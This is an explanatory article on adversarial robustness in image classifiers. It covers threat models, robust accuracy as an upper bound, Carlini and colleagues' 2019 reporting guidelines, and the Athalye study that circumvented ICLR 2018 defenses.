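# Threat models and reporting requirements for claims of adversarial robustness

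## What a robustness claim says, and where the reporting rules came from

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. The alteration can be too small for a person to notice, yet an image classifier that correctly labeled the original photograph a cat may label the altered copy a truck. A defense is any change to a model, or to the system around it, meant to keep the outputs correct or safe under such attacks.

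For years, most papers' claims about how well their proposed defenses worked did not last. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, observed that few defenses had withstood attackers who knew how the defenses worked, and that other researchers soon found errors in most of the papers proposing them. Their document is the best-known attempt to write down what an evaluation should do and what a paper should report. Its rules make sense only with some definitions, which a single classifier can illustrate.

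### One classifier, two accuracies

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of color photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, frogs and trucks. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) trained a common type of neural network on these images. Its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs it classified correctly, was 95%.

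Suppose an attacker can change each of the 3,072 numbers in an image by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. The images look the same to a human viewer, but an ordinary network's accuracy drops to roughly zero. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the worst alteration the attacker is allowed to make.

The word "allowed" needs a definition, and the threat model supplies it. A threat model states three things about the attacker:

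- the goal, which for the CIFAR-10 classifier might be any wrong label at all, or one particular wrong label;
- the knowledge, which runs from white-box access, where the attacker knows the whole model and defense, to black-box access, where the attacker can only submit inputs and look at the outputs;
- the capabilities, above all the perturbation set, meaning the altered inputs that the attacker may submit in place of a given original.

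For images, the perturbation set usually contains every image within a fixed distance of the original. That distance is the budget, written ε, which is 0.031 in the example.

### Why attacks only give an upper bound

Write $f$ for the classifier, $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$ for the test images with their true labels, and $S(x)$ for the perturbation set around an image $x$. Robust accuracy is then

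$$
\mathrm{RA}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{x'\in S(x_i)}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x')=y_i\big],
\qquad S(x)=\{x' : D(x,x')\le\varepsilon\},
$$

where $D$ is the chosen distance. The bracket equals 1 when the classifier gives the right label and 0 when it does not. Because of the minimum, a test image counts as correct only if the classifier labels every image in its perturbation set correctly, and a single failure anywhere in the set turns the whole term to 0. The original image belongs to its own perturbation set, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. With a budget of zero the two coincide.

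Carlini and colleagues express the same idea with a loss function, as the expected value of the largest loss the attacker can cause within the budget. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, this equals one minus robust accuracy. They also mention the average or median distance from a test input to its nearest adversarial example, a measure that doesn't require a budget.

The minimum is hard to find because the perturbation set is too large to check exhaustively. If each number in a CIFAR-10 image can move up to eight brightness levels in either direction, it has 17 possible values, and the set around one image holds roughly 17 to the power of 3,072 images. Random sampling works well for estimating average behavior but is poor at finding rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails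 once in a billion. Researchers therefore run attacks, which search the set for an image the model misclassifies, usually by following the gradient of the model's loss.

A successful search settles the matter for that image, since its term in the sum is 0. A failed search settles nothing, because a bad image may exist that the search missed. If $a(x)$ is the altered image that an attack returns, always from within $S(x)$, it follows that

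$$
\mathrm{RA}(f)\;\le\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(a(x_i))=y_i\big].
$$

A paper measures the right-hand side, which is an upper bound on robust accuracy. A weak attack makes this bound loose.

Accuracy measured under one attack can be far higher than a defense's true robust accuracy, as happened with thermometer encoding. This defense replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros before the network receives it. Its designers combined it with adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples generated during training, and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues reproduced that result with the designers' own attack, then reduced the accuracy to 30% with a better one. The model was the same in both tests, so its robust accuracy had been at most 30% from the start. Plain adversarial training, as proposed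 by Aleksander Mądry and colleagues, reached 47% in the same comparison, so ranking the two defenses by their published numbers would have put the worse one first.

The better attack was adaptive, meaning that it was designed with knowledge of the particular defense and limited only by the threat model. Running several attacks tightens the bound further if the evaluator combines their results image by image. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on 40 of 100 test images and another fools it on 30 different ones. Separately, they leave accuracies of 60% and 70%. An attacker who uses whichever attack works on each image leaves 30%, and Carlini and colleagues want papers to report this last figure.

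A lower bound on robustness requires a mathematical proof that no image within the budget changes the label. Carlini and colleagues prefer such proofs where they are available, but in 2019 the proofs mostly worked for networks designed with them in mind, and the best unproven defenses had far higher estimated robustness. A proof also covers only the inputs checked, so it doesn't guarantee robustness on new images. Most published robustness figures are still upper bounds, though they look like measurements.

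### A specimen claim, taken apart

Athalye and colleagues give an example of what a complete claim might look like: a defense achieves 90% accuracy under ℓ∞ distortion with ε = 0.031 when the attacker has "full white-box access". This specifies the accuracy, the distance metric, the maximum perturbation, and the attacker's access.

"90% accuracy" here means robust accuracy. The model should still classify at least nine in ten test inputs correctly, whatever permitted images the attacker submits. The sentence doesn't include the dataset, which would have to be given in the surrounding paper. The dataset matters because 90% is much easier to achieve on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, than on CIFAR-10.

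The symbol ℓ∞ means that the size of a change is measured by the largest change to any single value, so the attacker may change every pixel slightly but none of them heavily. The number 0.031 is the largest change allowed. It is for pixel values between 0 and 1, where it corresponds to 8/256, and would be meaningless to a reader who assumed values from 0 to 255.

Athalye and colleagues use "full white-box access" to mean that the attacker knows the network's architecture and weights, as well as the defense itself. If the defense draws random numbers while it runs, the attacker knows their distribution but not the values drawn. The researchers spell this out because earlier papers had used "white-box", "grey-box", "black-box" and "no-box" in conflicting ways, and they advise authors to list what the attacker knows instead of relying on the label.

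The claim omits the attacker's goal, although a bare accuracy figure implies that any wrong label counts as a success. It also omits clean accuracy. A reader can infer that clean accuracy is at least 90%, but not whether the defense lowered it by five points or not at all. The absence of a limit on the attacker's computing time is deliberate. Athalye and colleagues regard such limits as artificial, because slowing an attack from one second to ten does not make the model more robust.

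To refute the claim, someone has to produce altered test images, each within 0.031 of its original in every pixel value, on which the model's accuracy falls below 90%. An attacker who fools the model by changing a handful of pixels by much more than 0.031 has learned something useful about it but has not refuted the claim.

### From spam filters to a checklist

The practice of describing the attacker before judging the system is older than deep learning. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey of twenty years of the field, Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) complain of a widespread belief that the field began in 2014, when deep networks turned out to be vulnerable. In the mid-2000s, researchers were already showing that spammers could get past a linear filter with small edits to a message, for instance by exploiting "good words". In 2006, Marco Barreno and colleagues sorted attacks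 on learning systems into categories including evasion, which alters the inputs to a finished model, and poisoning, which tampers with the data a model learns from. Battista Biggio and colleagues set out a structured threat model in 2013. The division of a threat model into the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability comes from this early security work, and by 2019 Carlini and colleagues were describing these as the parts a threat model typically contains.

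Rules specifically for defense papers took shape in 2018, when Athalye and colleagues re-examined a group of defenses from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found most of them much weaker than claimed. They ended their paper with three pieces of advice: define a realistic threat model, make specific and testable claims, and evaluate against adaptive attacks. To make claims testable, they also asked for source code and a trained model.

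The same paper won a best-paper award at ICML, another large conference, so its authors gave a second talk, which they used for advice on evaluation. Carlini (2018) turned that advice into a web page, *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, dated May 2018 and last updated in December. The page is almost entirely about how to attack. Carlini compares a defense that stops only known attacks to a cipher that shifts each letter by 14 places because an adversary has learned to undo a shift of 13. He also covers practical matters such as the number of search steps and the choice of starting points. The page now has a notice at the top that the advice is out of date, with a referral to the 2019 guidelines.

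Those guidelines combined the web page's advice on carrying out attacks with the paper's requirements for claims. They also required papers to report clean accuracy, which was in neither set of 2018 advice.

### The 2019 guidelines

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* is dated 18 February 2019 and has nine authors from Google Brain, MIT and the University of Tübingen. Two of them, Carlini and Athalye, had broken many defenses between them, and a third, Mądry, had helped create the defense that best survived their scrutiny. Roughly half of the paper covers general principles, which the authors expected to last, and the other half is a checklist of mistakes that were common at the time.

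"On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" gives three common motives for studying robustness. The first is security, since people will attack a spam filter or a malware detector if they profit from its errors. The paper expresses less confidence in the often-repeated example of an attacker who alters road signs to confuse self-driving cars, because few people have a financial reason to do it. The second motive is reliability in the worst case. If a determined adversary cannot make a system fail, chance events probably will not either. The third is scientific. By 2019, machines matched or beat people on several tasks, yet small perturbations could push their accuracy below that of the most uninformed human, which suggests that the two make decisions in quite different ways.

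The motive for an evaluation affects which tests make sense. An evaluation of one spam detector, whose model real attackers cannot inspect, needs different tests from an evaluation of the worst-case behavior of a car's vision system. The authors therefore do not prescribe a single procedure, but they insist that every evaluation state a threat model and include adaptive attacks.

The checklist has three tiers. "Common severe flaws" has nine entries, "common pitfalls" another nine, and "special-case pitfalls" seven. An error in the severe tier, the authors warn, is likely to leave an evaluation with "fundamental and irredeemable flaws". Five of its nine entries concern what a paper must report or release:

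- a precise threat model that states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, assumes that the attacker knows how the defense works, and justifies any limit on the size of changes;
- the trained models and the source code, with installation instructions and a one-line script that runs the full defense on an input;
- clean accuracy, together with a curve of the trade-off at different rejection thresholds if the defense can refuse to classify an input;
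- a curve of attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the stated goal) against the budget, extended far enough that the attacks eventually always succeed;
- a description of the attacks, including all their settings.

Three of the other entries are about running the attacks properly. They are to use adaptive attacks on the complete defense, to run sanity tests (a larger budget should never make an attack less successful), and to check that adaptive attacks beat all others. The remaining entry, which comes first on the list, is a warning not to follow the list mindlessly.

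The lower tiers deal mostly with attack technique but include a few reporting duties. Authors who compare their defense with an older one should use the older one's corrected figure. If a defense claimed 99% and later work cut it to 80%, they should report 80%. Authors who propose a defense for images alone should say so. Under the special-case tier, authors should also state whether their attacks aim at a particular wrong label or at any wrong label. This placement is odd, because the severe tier requires every threat model to state the attacker's goal.

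Carlini and colleagues call the items "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. Mądry's adversarial training did not satisfy all of them, although it was one of the strongest defenses then known, and a useless defense probably could. They included each item because they knew of several failed evaluations in which it would have exposed the error. They ask readers not to use the list to decide whether an evaluation is good enough.

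This is hard to reconcile with the word "irredeemable", and the two statements fit some entries better than others. A competent evaluator may have good reasons to skip a particular sanity test. It is harder to justify leaving out the threat model or clean accuracy, since without them readers don't know what the claim covers or how much accuracy the defense loses on clean inputs. But complete reporting does not make a claim true, and the guidelines call for outsiders to keep re-testing published defenses even if every paper follows every item. They give an estimate that only one paper re-evaluated existing defenses for every ten that proposed new ones.

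They also called the guidelines a living document. They put the source text in a public repository, left the list of authors open to additions, and planned to change the checklist as old mistakes gave way to new ones. The repository's changelog has only two entries, one for the first version and one for a note on author order two days later. Both are dated 2018, evidently a mistake for 2019. The source text changed after the version of 18 February, with the addition of advice on restarting attacks from several random points and a passage on computing limits, according to which a limit on the attacker's computation might be interesting if someone could prove that every attack needs, say, 2³⁰ gradient evaluations. The changelog lists no revision after 2019, but it also omits these additions, so it does not rule out a later revision.

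The central reporting rules are now common advice. Tekeste and colleagues (2026) list as established best practice specifying attack configurations, reporting clean and robust accuracy under equal budgets, and disclosing the limits on queries and computation in black-box tests.

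## Why a claim without a threat model cannot be tested

An experiment can refute the example claim of 90% accuracy because the claim specifies which attackers it covers. The sentence "our model is robust to adversarial attacks" does not specify them, so no experiment can settle whether it is true.

Both are universal statements, since they assert something about every attacker in a set. Write $A$ for the set of attackers that a claim covers and $r$ for the accuracy that the model should keep. An attacker $a$ replaces each test image $x_i$ with an altered image $a(x_i)$. The claim is then

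$$
\text{for every } a\in A:\qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(a(x_i))=y_i\big]\;\ge\; r .
$$

The threat model defines $A$. If $A$ covers every possible choice of images from the perturbation sets, the formula means that robust accuracy is at least $r$.

One attacker in $A$ who pushes accuracy below $r$ refutes the claim, but no number of failed attackers can prove it. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, describes this asymmetry for computer security as a whole: observation can show that a system is insecure but never that it is secure. Nobody can therefore refute the claim that some measure is necessary for security, because that would require a system that lacks the measure and is known to be secure. The claim that a measure is sufficient always remains open to refutation. Defense papers make claims of this second kind, provided that they fix $A$ and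 $r$ in advance.

Adding attackers to $A$ makes a claim stronger and easier to refute. A defense that holds against attackers who know everything about it also holds against attackers who know less, so a white-box claim includes the corresponding black-box claim, and a successful black-box attack refutes both.

### Filling in the missing attackers

Suppose a designer publishes the claim "our model is robust to adversarial attacks", and a researcher uses the model's weights to reduce its accuracy from 95% to 3%. The designer can answer that the claim never covered attackers with access to the weights. A second researcher gets the same result by querying the model 50,000 times per image, and the designer answers that no real service would allow so many queries. A third needs only 500 queries but changes pixel values by 0.05, and the designer answers that the change is too visible.

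Each reply is reasonable on its own, and many threat models contain such limits. But the designer sets the limits after seeing the attacks, so $A$ shrinks until it contains only attackers who fail. Any model, even one with no defense, can be called robust if the attackers who fool it are excluded in this way.

A reader may instead read the sentence literally and assume that $A$ contains every attacker. The claim is then false before anyone runs an experiment, because an attacker with no limits can replace the photograph of a cat with a photograph of a truck. Carlini and colleagues list other attacks, such as flipping bits in the network's weights or planting a backdoor in the model. These attacks work on any classifier, so we learn nothing about the particular defense by refuting the claim this way. They conclude that without a threat model, defense proposals are often "either not falsifiable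 or trivially falsifiable".

$A$ can also be read more narrowly, as containing only the attacks that the designers ran. The conclusion of *Defense-GAN* (2018) suggests this reading. The defense replaces each input with a similar image produced by a generative model. According to the conclusion, it "does not assume a particular attack model" and was effective against "most commonly considered attack strategies". The first phrase may mean only that the designers did not train the defense against one specific attack, which would be an advantage. Together, the phrases could cover any attacker or only the attackers in the experiments. On the narrow reading, the claim only records past tests, so a new attack cannot refute it, even though a real attacker could use one.

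Specialists can fill some such gaps by convention. A reader of a CIFAR-10 robustness claim may well assume an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, because so many papers use it. Conventions are less reliable for the attacker's knowledge, as the dispute over input transformations below illustrates, and they don't help readers from outside the field. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) therefore defines a robustness claim as an explicit assertion that an identified system will maintain stated behavior under specified conditions, by stated acceptance criteria. Auditors need that assertion before they can judge the evidence for it. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) proposes that the documentation describe the threat model in a short section from which anyone who thinks of a new threat can tell whether it is in scope.

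### What counts as a break

If designers have to fix $A$ in advance, researchers who attack the defense have to stay within it. Carlini and colleagues make this a rule for attack papers. They give the example of a defense whose designers claim robustness to changes with an ℓ2 norm of at most 1.5. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A researcher then finds adversarial examples in which no value changes by more than 0.1, which is an ℓ∞ limit. This result is useful, they write, because it suggests that the defense may have limited value in practice. But it does not count as a break, since the designers never claimed robustness to such changes.

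Changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 gives an ℓ2 norm of 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.5, far above the permitted 1.5. If the researcher changes no value by more than about 0.027, however, the ℓ2 norm can't exceed 1.5, and every adversarial example found this way counts toward a break. An ℓ2 attacker can also make changes that the ℓ∞ attacker cannot, such as switching two color values from 0 to 1, which gives an ℓ2 norm of about 1.4. An adversarial example counts if the altered image lies inside the claimed set, whatever method produced it.

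Mądry's adversarial training is a real example of this. Its designers claimed robustness under ℓ∞. In 2017 Sharma and Chen attacked it with examples built around the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the sizes of all changes. Athalye and colleagues cite that work as evidence that training only on ℓ∞ examples gives limited robustness under other distances, but they also report that their own attacks did not invalidate the designers' claims. The two findings are compatible, and a reader choosing a defense needs both.

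Cryptographers deal with the same distinction. The designers of DFC, a candidate for the Advanced Encryption Standard, offered a proof, under a certain mathematical model, that one component protected the cipher against some attacks. Other researchers then attacked weakened versions of the cipher in ways the model did not cover. According to *Status Report on the First Round*, an account of the competition by NIST, the US standards institute, these attacks called the value of the proof into question. The designers conceded that provable security is "not a panacea outside its domain of applicability", but maintained that it still added something.

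### Nine defenses at ICLR 2018

Athalye and colleagues followed the rule in their study of defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, which produced the thermometer-encoding result. They later counted 13 defense papers at the conference, and the study covered the nine they classed as white-box and without a mathematical proof. The papers they left out included two with proofs and one that argued only for black-box robustness.

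They attacked each defense on a dataset for which its designers had claimed robustness, and kept to the designers' limits on the attacker. Where a paper covered both MNIST and a larger dataset, they used the larger one. The attacker had full white-box access, as in their example claim. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in many classes, their attacks had to produce a specific wrong label, chosen at random. This is harder than producing any wrong label, which would be enough to break a defense, but they required it because confusing two breeds of dog would mean little.

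"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" notes that it is often easy to fool a model with invisible changes if the attacker ignores the threat model. The paper therefore attacks each defense within the threat model the defense claimed, and reports circumventing six of nine defenses completely and one partially. Because the attacks stayed within those threat models, they showed that the original evaluations were inadequate and the claims wrong.

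| Defense | Images | Attacker's budget | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality, a detector of altered inputs | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 5% |
| Input transformations, which clean up the image first | ImageNet | smallest ℓ2 budget in the original paper | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning, which switches off random neurons | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
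| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves inputs toward typical images | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 0.005 (ℓ2, normalized by number of pixels) | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training, a two-stage variant | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 (ℓ∞) | 15% |

The table gives figures for each defense alone, though some designers also combined theirs with adversarial training. Thermometer encoding is therefore listed at 0%, not the 30% it kept in that combination.

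Athalye and colleagues only partly broke Defense-GAN, which replaces each input with the closest image its generative model can produce. They found adversarial examples among the images the model can produce. A perfect version of the defense would leave these unchanged, so by this argument the underlying idea provides no protection. The actual software finds the closest image only approximately, and this imperfection disrupted the attack. A second attack, designed for the actual software, reduced accuracy to 55%.

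These results were hard to dispute because the threat models had already fixed the permitted changes and the attacker's knowledge. The paper introducing random resizing and padding tested an attack tuned to a small collection of random patterns, which left the model correct on 32.8% of the images it had originally classified correctly. The paper dismissed an attack over many more patterns as "computationally impossible", which was a prediction about what attackers could achieve and did not exclude any attacker from the threat model. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over freshly sampled patterns at each step of the search, and accuracy fell to zero. PixelDefend had similarly ruled out an attack on the complete defense because of the computation required and the difficulty of computing gradients. It claimed 46% accuracy, which the new attack reduced to 9%.

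The same conditions make the two surviving defenses more credible. Researchers who had circumvented seven other defenses could not reduce the accuracy of adversarial training or its cascade variant below what their designers had claimed. This is stronger evidence of robustness than the designers' own tests, though it is not proof.

### Two disputed claims

For two of the nine papers, Athalye and colleagues cite private correspondence about what the designers had meant to claim. One is *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017). Its strongest methods include image quilting, which rebuilds a picture from small patches of unaltered photographs. Athalye and colleagues report that they reduced the accuracy of the strongest defense to 0%, but they add in a footnote, citing personal communication with the designers, that it may be stronger against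 an attacker without complete information about the quilting process.

In a version of their paper dated 25 January 2018, Guo and colleagues limit what the attacker knows but do not keep to that limit. They define a "gray-box" attacker who knows the network's architecture and parameters but is unaware of the defense. They acknowledge that their defenses assume the attacker does not know the transformation, and they leave attacks designed against the transformations to future work. Yet they also aim for defenses that remain effective when the attacker has information about the defense strategy, and they criticize other defenses for violating Kerckhoffs' principle, which holds that a system should stay secure even if attackers know how it works. In one place they describe gray-box results as robustness "in the white-box setting".

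The attack by Athalye and colleagues used knowledge of the transformations, so it refutes the claim about informed attackers but falls outside the gray-box definition. They state that they kept to every paper's original threat model, but that is open to question here because this paper had more than one.

The other case is the detector in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018). Local intrinsic dimensionality measures how quickly the number of neighboring data points grows with distance from an input. The researchers found higher values for adversarial examples than for ordinary images, and trained a classifier to tell them apart. They also tried an adaptive white-box attack that penalized high values, but it failed against the full detector on every image they tried. Athalye and colleagues report, again from correspondence,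 that the designers did not intend the method as a defense, but they tested it because readers might wonder whether it would work as one.

Their attack ignored the detector and generated images that the classifier mislabeled with high confidence. The detector accepted 97% of them as ordinary, compared with 98% of unaltered images. The attack requires no knowledge of the detector, so the result refutes both white-box claims and weaker ones. In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) independently found the measure ineffective on adversarial examples crafted with a different network.

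The disclaimer appears in a version dated 14 March 2018, after the study by Athalye and colleagues came out. In it, Ma and colleagues write that their main goal is to characterize adversarial examples, and that a "pure defense method" would require stronger assumptions about the threat model. They describe the detector as robust to the "normal low confidence" version of one attack, and leave variations in confidence to future work. The high-confidence attack does not contradict that narrower wording. But in the same version, they conclude from the failed adaptive attack that building the measure into an attack does not make detection harder. A reader could easily take this for a claim of white-box robustness.

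In both papers, $A$ depends on which passage one reads. Four of the six complete breaks do not depend on how one interprets these two papers, so the study's main finding holds even if a reader excludes both.

### What a precise claim is worth

A precise threat model does not guarantee that a claim is true, but it allows outsiders to show when the claim is false. The claim for thermometer encoding specified a dataset, a distance and a budget, yet the reported accuracy was wrong by 50 percentage points. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), many early robustness claims proved over-optimistic despite well-defined threat models. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) reduced two more defenses to 0% accuracy with existing techniques. In *On Adaptive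 Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen others, each under the threat model its designers had claimed.

A claim can also be precise and true but of little interest. Cascade adversarial training kept about the accuracy its designers had claimed, roughly 16% at a budget of 0.015, while Mądry's version of adversarial training kept over 70% at the same budget. Designers can make almost any claim safe from refutation by lowering $r$ or shrinking the budget, and the claim will still be testable. Falsifiability is therefore a minimum requirement, and readers still have to ask whether the attackers in $A$ resemble any they care about.

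In their conference talk, Athalye and colleagues give two definitions of an adversarial example. The first, "inputs specifically crafted to fool a neural network", is correct but hard to formalize. The second, a misclassified input within distance ε of the original, is easy to formalize, and claims based on it can be tested, but it leaves out much of what the first covers.

A failed attack does not prove that a defense is robust, even when the threat model is exact. The adaptive attack by Ma and colleagues failed every time against a detector, but other researchers then fooled the detector without targeting it. According to Athalye and colleagues, the attack's search had got stuck because the nearest neighbors change as the image changes, and the gradient does not account for this. According to the talk, the purpose of an evaluation is therefore to try, and fail, to show that the defense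 is wrong. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard the designers tried.

Even an unrefuted claim may not last. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) compares security claims to scientific theories and adds that "all security claims have a lifetime", since the attack model may need refinement later. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) draws on the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos to argue that such claims should be revised in response to counterexamples. On this view, designers whose defense has failed may reasonably publish a narrower claim that excludes the successful attacker. Unlike the evasive designer described earlier, they give up the old claim and present the new one as new. Changing the defense itself after a successful attack raises separate problems about which version outsiders are testing.

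Mathematical proofs need the same precision. A proof can cover attackers nobody has thought of only if $A$ is defined exactly, and the sentence "our model is robust to adversarial attacks" does not define it. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs* says that clear threat models, together with relatively small networks, made several methods of proof possible for image classifiers.

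## Stating the attacker's goal and knowledge

To test a robustness claim, an outsider needs to know what counts as a successful attack and what the attacker may know. Researchers have used several definitions of success and at least four names for one kind of attacker. A paper therefore needs to define these terms even for a CIFAR-10 classifier, where success seems to mean a wrong label and full knowledge seems to mean knowing the network's weights.

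### What counts as success

Let $y$ be the true label of an image, $x'$ an altered version of it, and $f(x')$ the label that the model gives the altered version. Papers on classifiers mostly use one of three conditions:

- untargeted misclassification, $f(x')\neq y$, where any wrong label will do;
- targeted misclassification, $f(x')=t$, where the attacker picks the wrong label $t$ in advance;
- source-to-target misclassification, $y=s$ and $f(x')=t$, where the attacker starts from one particular class and needs one particular wrong label, such as trucks that the model labels as frogs.

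A language model usually has no single right answer, so its threat models need other conditions.

Terms for the attacker's goal are not standard. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), Nicolas Papernot and colleagues use "targeted" for any input that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class, including a meaningless pattern with no true class. They reserve "source/target" for attacks that start from a specific input. Carlini and colleagues use the two terms for the same attack. Papernot and colleagues also list a weaker goal, confidence reduction, in which the attacker only makes the model less confident in its answer. Such an attack can leave the label, and therefore robust accuracy, unchanged.

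Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, since the chosen label is wrong. Producing a chosen label is therefore a stronger result for an attacker than merely causing an error. For a defender, resisting untargeted attacks is the stronger result, because a model that resists them also resists every targeted attack within the same budget, while a model that resists targeted attacks may still make other errors.

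Untargeted attacks can succeed far more often than targeted ones. Suppose that for each CIFAR-10 test image, the attacker can reach exactly one of the nine wrong labels within the budget. A particular cat image, for example, can be misclassified as a dog but as nothing else. An untargeted attacker succeeds on every image, so robust accuracy is zero. An attacker who must reach a randomly chosen wrong label succeeds on about one image in nine. A designer who tests only random targets could therefore report that 89% of attacks fail.

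A designer who claims untargeted robustness should still test both targeted and untargeted attacks. Carlini and colleagues point out that targeting each wrong label in turn sometimes works better than a single untargeted attack, because many untargeted attacks lower the model's confidence in the right label, while targeted attacks raise its confidence in a wrong one.

The word "wrong" also needs a reference point. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) defines an altered image as adversarial if the model labels it differently from the original. Other papers compare the model's label with the true label instead. If a model already mistakes a frog for a cat, an alteration that makes it answer "frog" counts as a success only under the first definition.

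Errors on unaltered images also inflate the usual attack success rate, as Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) point out in *SoK*, a systematization of research on what attackers know. If a model mislabels 24% of unaltered images, an attacker who changes nothing has a success rate of 24%. They suggest subtracting the square of the error rate on unaltered images from the square of the attack success rate. For one network with an error rate of 24.39%, an attack with a success rate of 95.56% scores about 0.85 out of 1.

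If a defense uses randomness, the same altered image may fool the model in one run and not in the next, so the paper also has to state whether the attacker must succeed in every run or can resubmit an image until one run succeeds. Athalye and colleagues tested two such defenses and counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong in ten runs out of ten. An image that fools the model in 90% of runs meets this standard only about 35% of the time. If the attacker can resubmit, an image that fools the model in only 10% of runs will succeed at least once in ten tries about 65% of the time.

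Some attackers want the classifier to be wrong with high confidence. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), first presented at a conference in 2013, assumes this goal and defines it as a quantity that the attacker optimizes. A spam message that is only just classified as legitimate would evade the classifier, but the defender could catch it by moving the threshold slightly. High-confidence examples also got past the detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality, as described above.

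### Malware and rejected inputs

An attacker trying to evade a malware detector wants a malicious program to pass as harmless, and usually gains nothing when the detector flags a harmless one. Carlini and colleagues therefore say that a defender may care only about malicious programs classified as harmless. Biggio and colleagues make the same restriction in their threat model, where the attacker always starts with a malicious sample.

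Accuracy averaged over all files can hide a detector's failure to catch malicious ones. Suppose a detector correctly classifies a test set of 900 harmless files and 100 malicious ones. If an attacker then disguises every malicious file so that the detector misses them all, its accuracy is still 90%. The useful figure is the share of malicious files that the detector still catches under attack.

Under the untargeted condition, an attack can also count as a success without achieving the attacker's goal. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that sorts malware into families; moving a file from family A to any other label counts as untargeted success. If the new label is family B, the classifier still recognizes the file as malware, and an attacker who wanted to get it past a scanner has failed. Someone who wants a scanner to block a competitor's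 software has the opposite goal. Designers should state which direction of misclassification the attacker wants, even when it seems obvious.

Some defenses refuse to classify inputs that look suspicious. Writing $\bot$ for a refusal, the untargeted condition becomes

$$
f(x')\notin\{y,\bot\}.
$$

When a defense includes a detector, the attacker has to produce a wrong label and avoid detection. Carlini and Wagner used this condition when they attacked ten detection methods from seven papers, and Fenaux and Kerschbaum also count an attack as successful only if the defender fails to detect it.

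One of the ten methods, by Kathrin Grosse and colleagues, adds an extra class for adversarial examples to a digit classifier. In one test by Carlini and Wagner, the model flagged 98.5% of altered digits as adversarial and correctly classified half of the rest, so the attacker succeeded on about 0.75% of the digits. But the formula for robust accuracy given earlier counts only the correct digit as a right answer, and by that formula the model's accuracy was also about 0.75%. A reader cannot interpret either number without knowing how the researchers counted flagged digits.

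Refusals suit a spam filter better than a system that must always answer, because an attacker who wants to disrupt the second kind of system may be satisfied with a refusal. If a refusal counts as a failed attack, a model that refuses everything would defeat every attacker, so designers also have to report how often the model refuses unaltered inputs.

### Listing what the attacker knows

In place of labels such as "white-box", Athalye and colleagues listed what a designer might reveal to the attacker or keep secret:

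- the model's architecture and its weights;
- the training algorithm and the training data;
- any randomness in use at test time, where the attacker may know the values drawn or only their distribution;
- if the weights are secret, whether the attacker may query the model, and whether the answers contain a score for every class or only the top label.

They find a threat model compelling only if the attacker knows at least the architecture and the training algorithm, and can query the model.

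Random resizing and padding, one of the ICLR 2018 defenses discussed above, illustrates how to fill in the list. The defense rescales a 299×299-pixel image to a random size from 299 to 330 pixels and places it at a random position on a black 331×331-pixel square. That gives 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. An ordinary Inception-v3 network trained on ImageNet then classifies the result. The table describes two attackers a designer might consider.

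| Item | Attacker who knows the defense | Attacker unaware of the defense |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Inception-v3 with the resizing and padding step | Inception-v3 alone |
| Weights | Known | Known |
| Training algorithm | Known | Known |
| Training data | Known (ImageNet) | Known (ImageNet) |
| Randomness | Range of sizes and positions known, each draw secret | Unaware that there is any |
| Query access | Unnecessary, since the attacker can run a copy | Not used |

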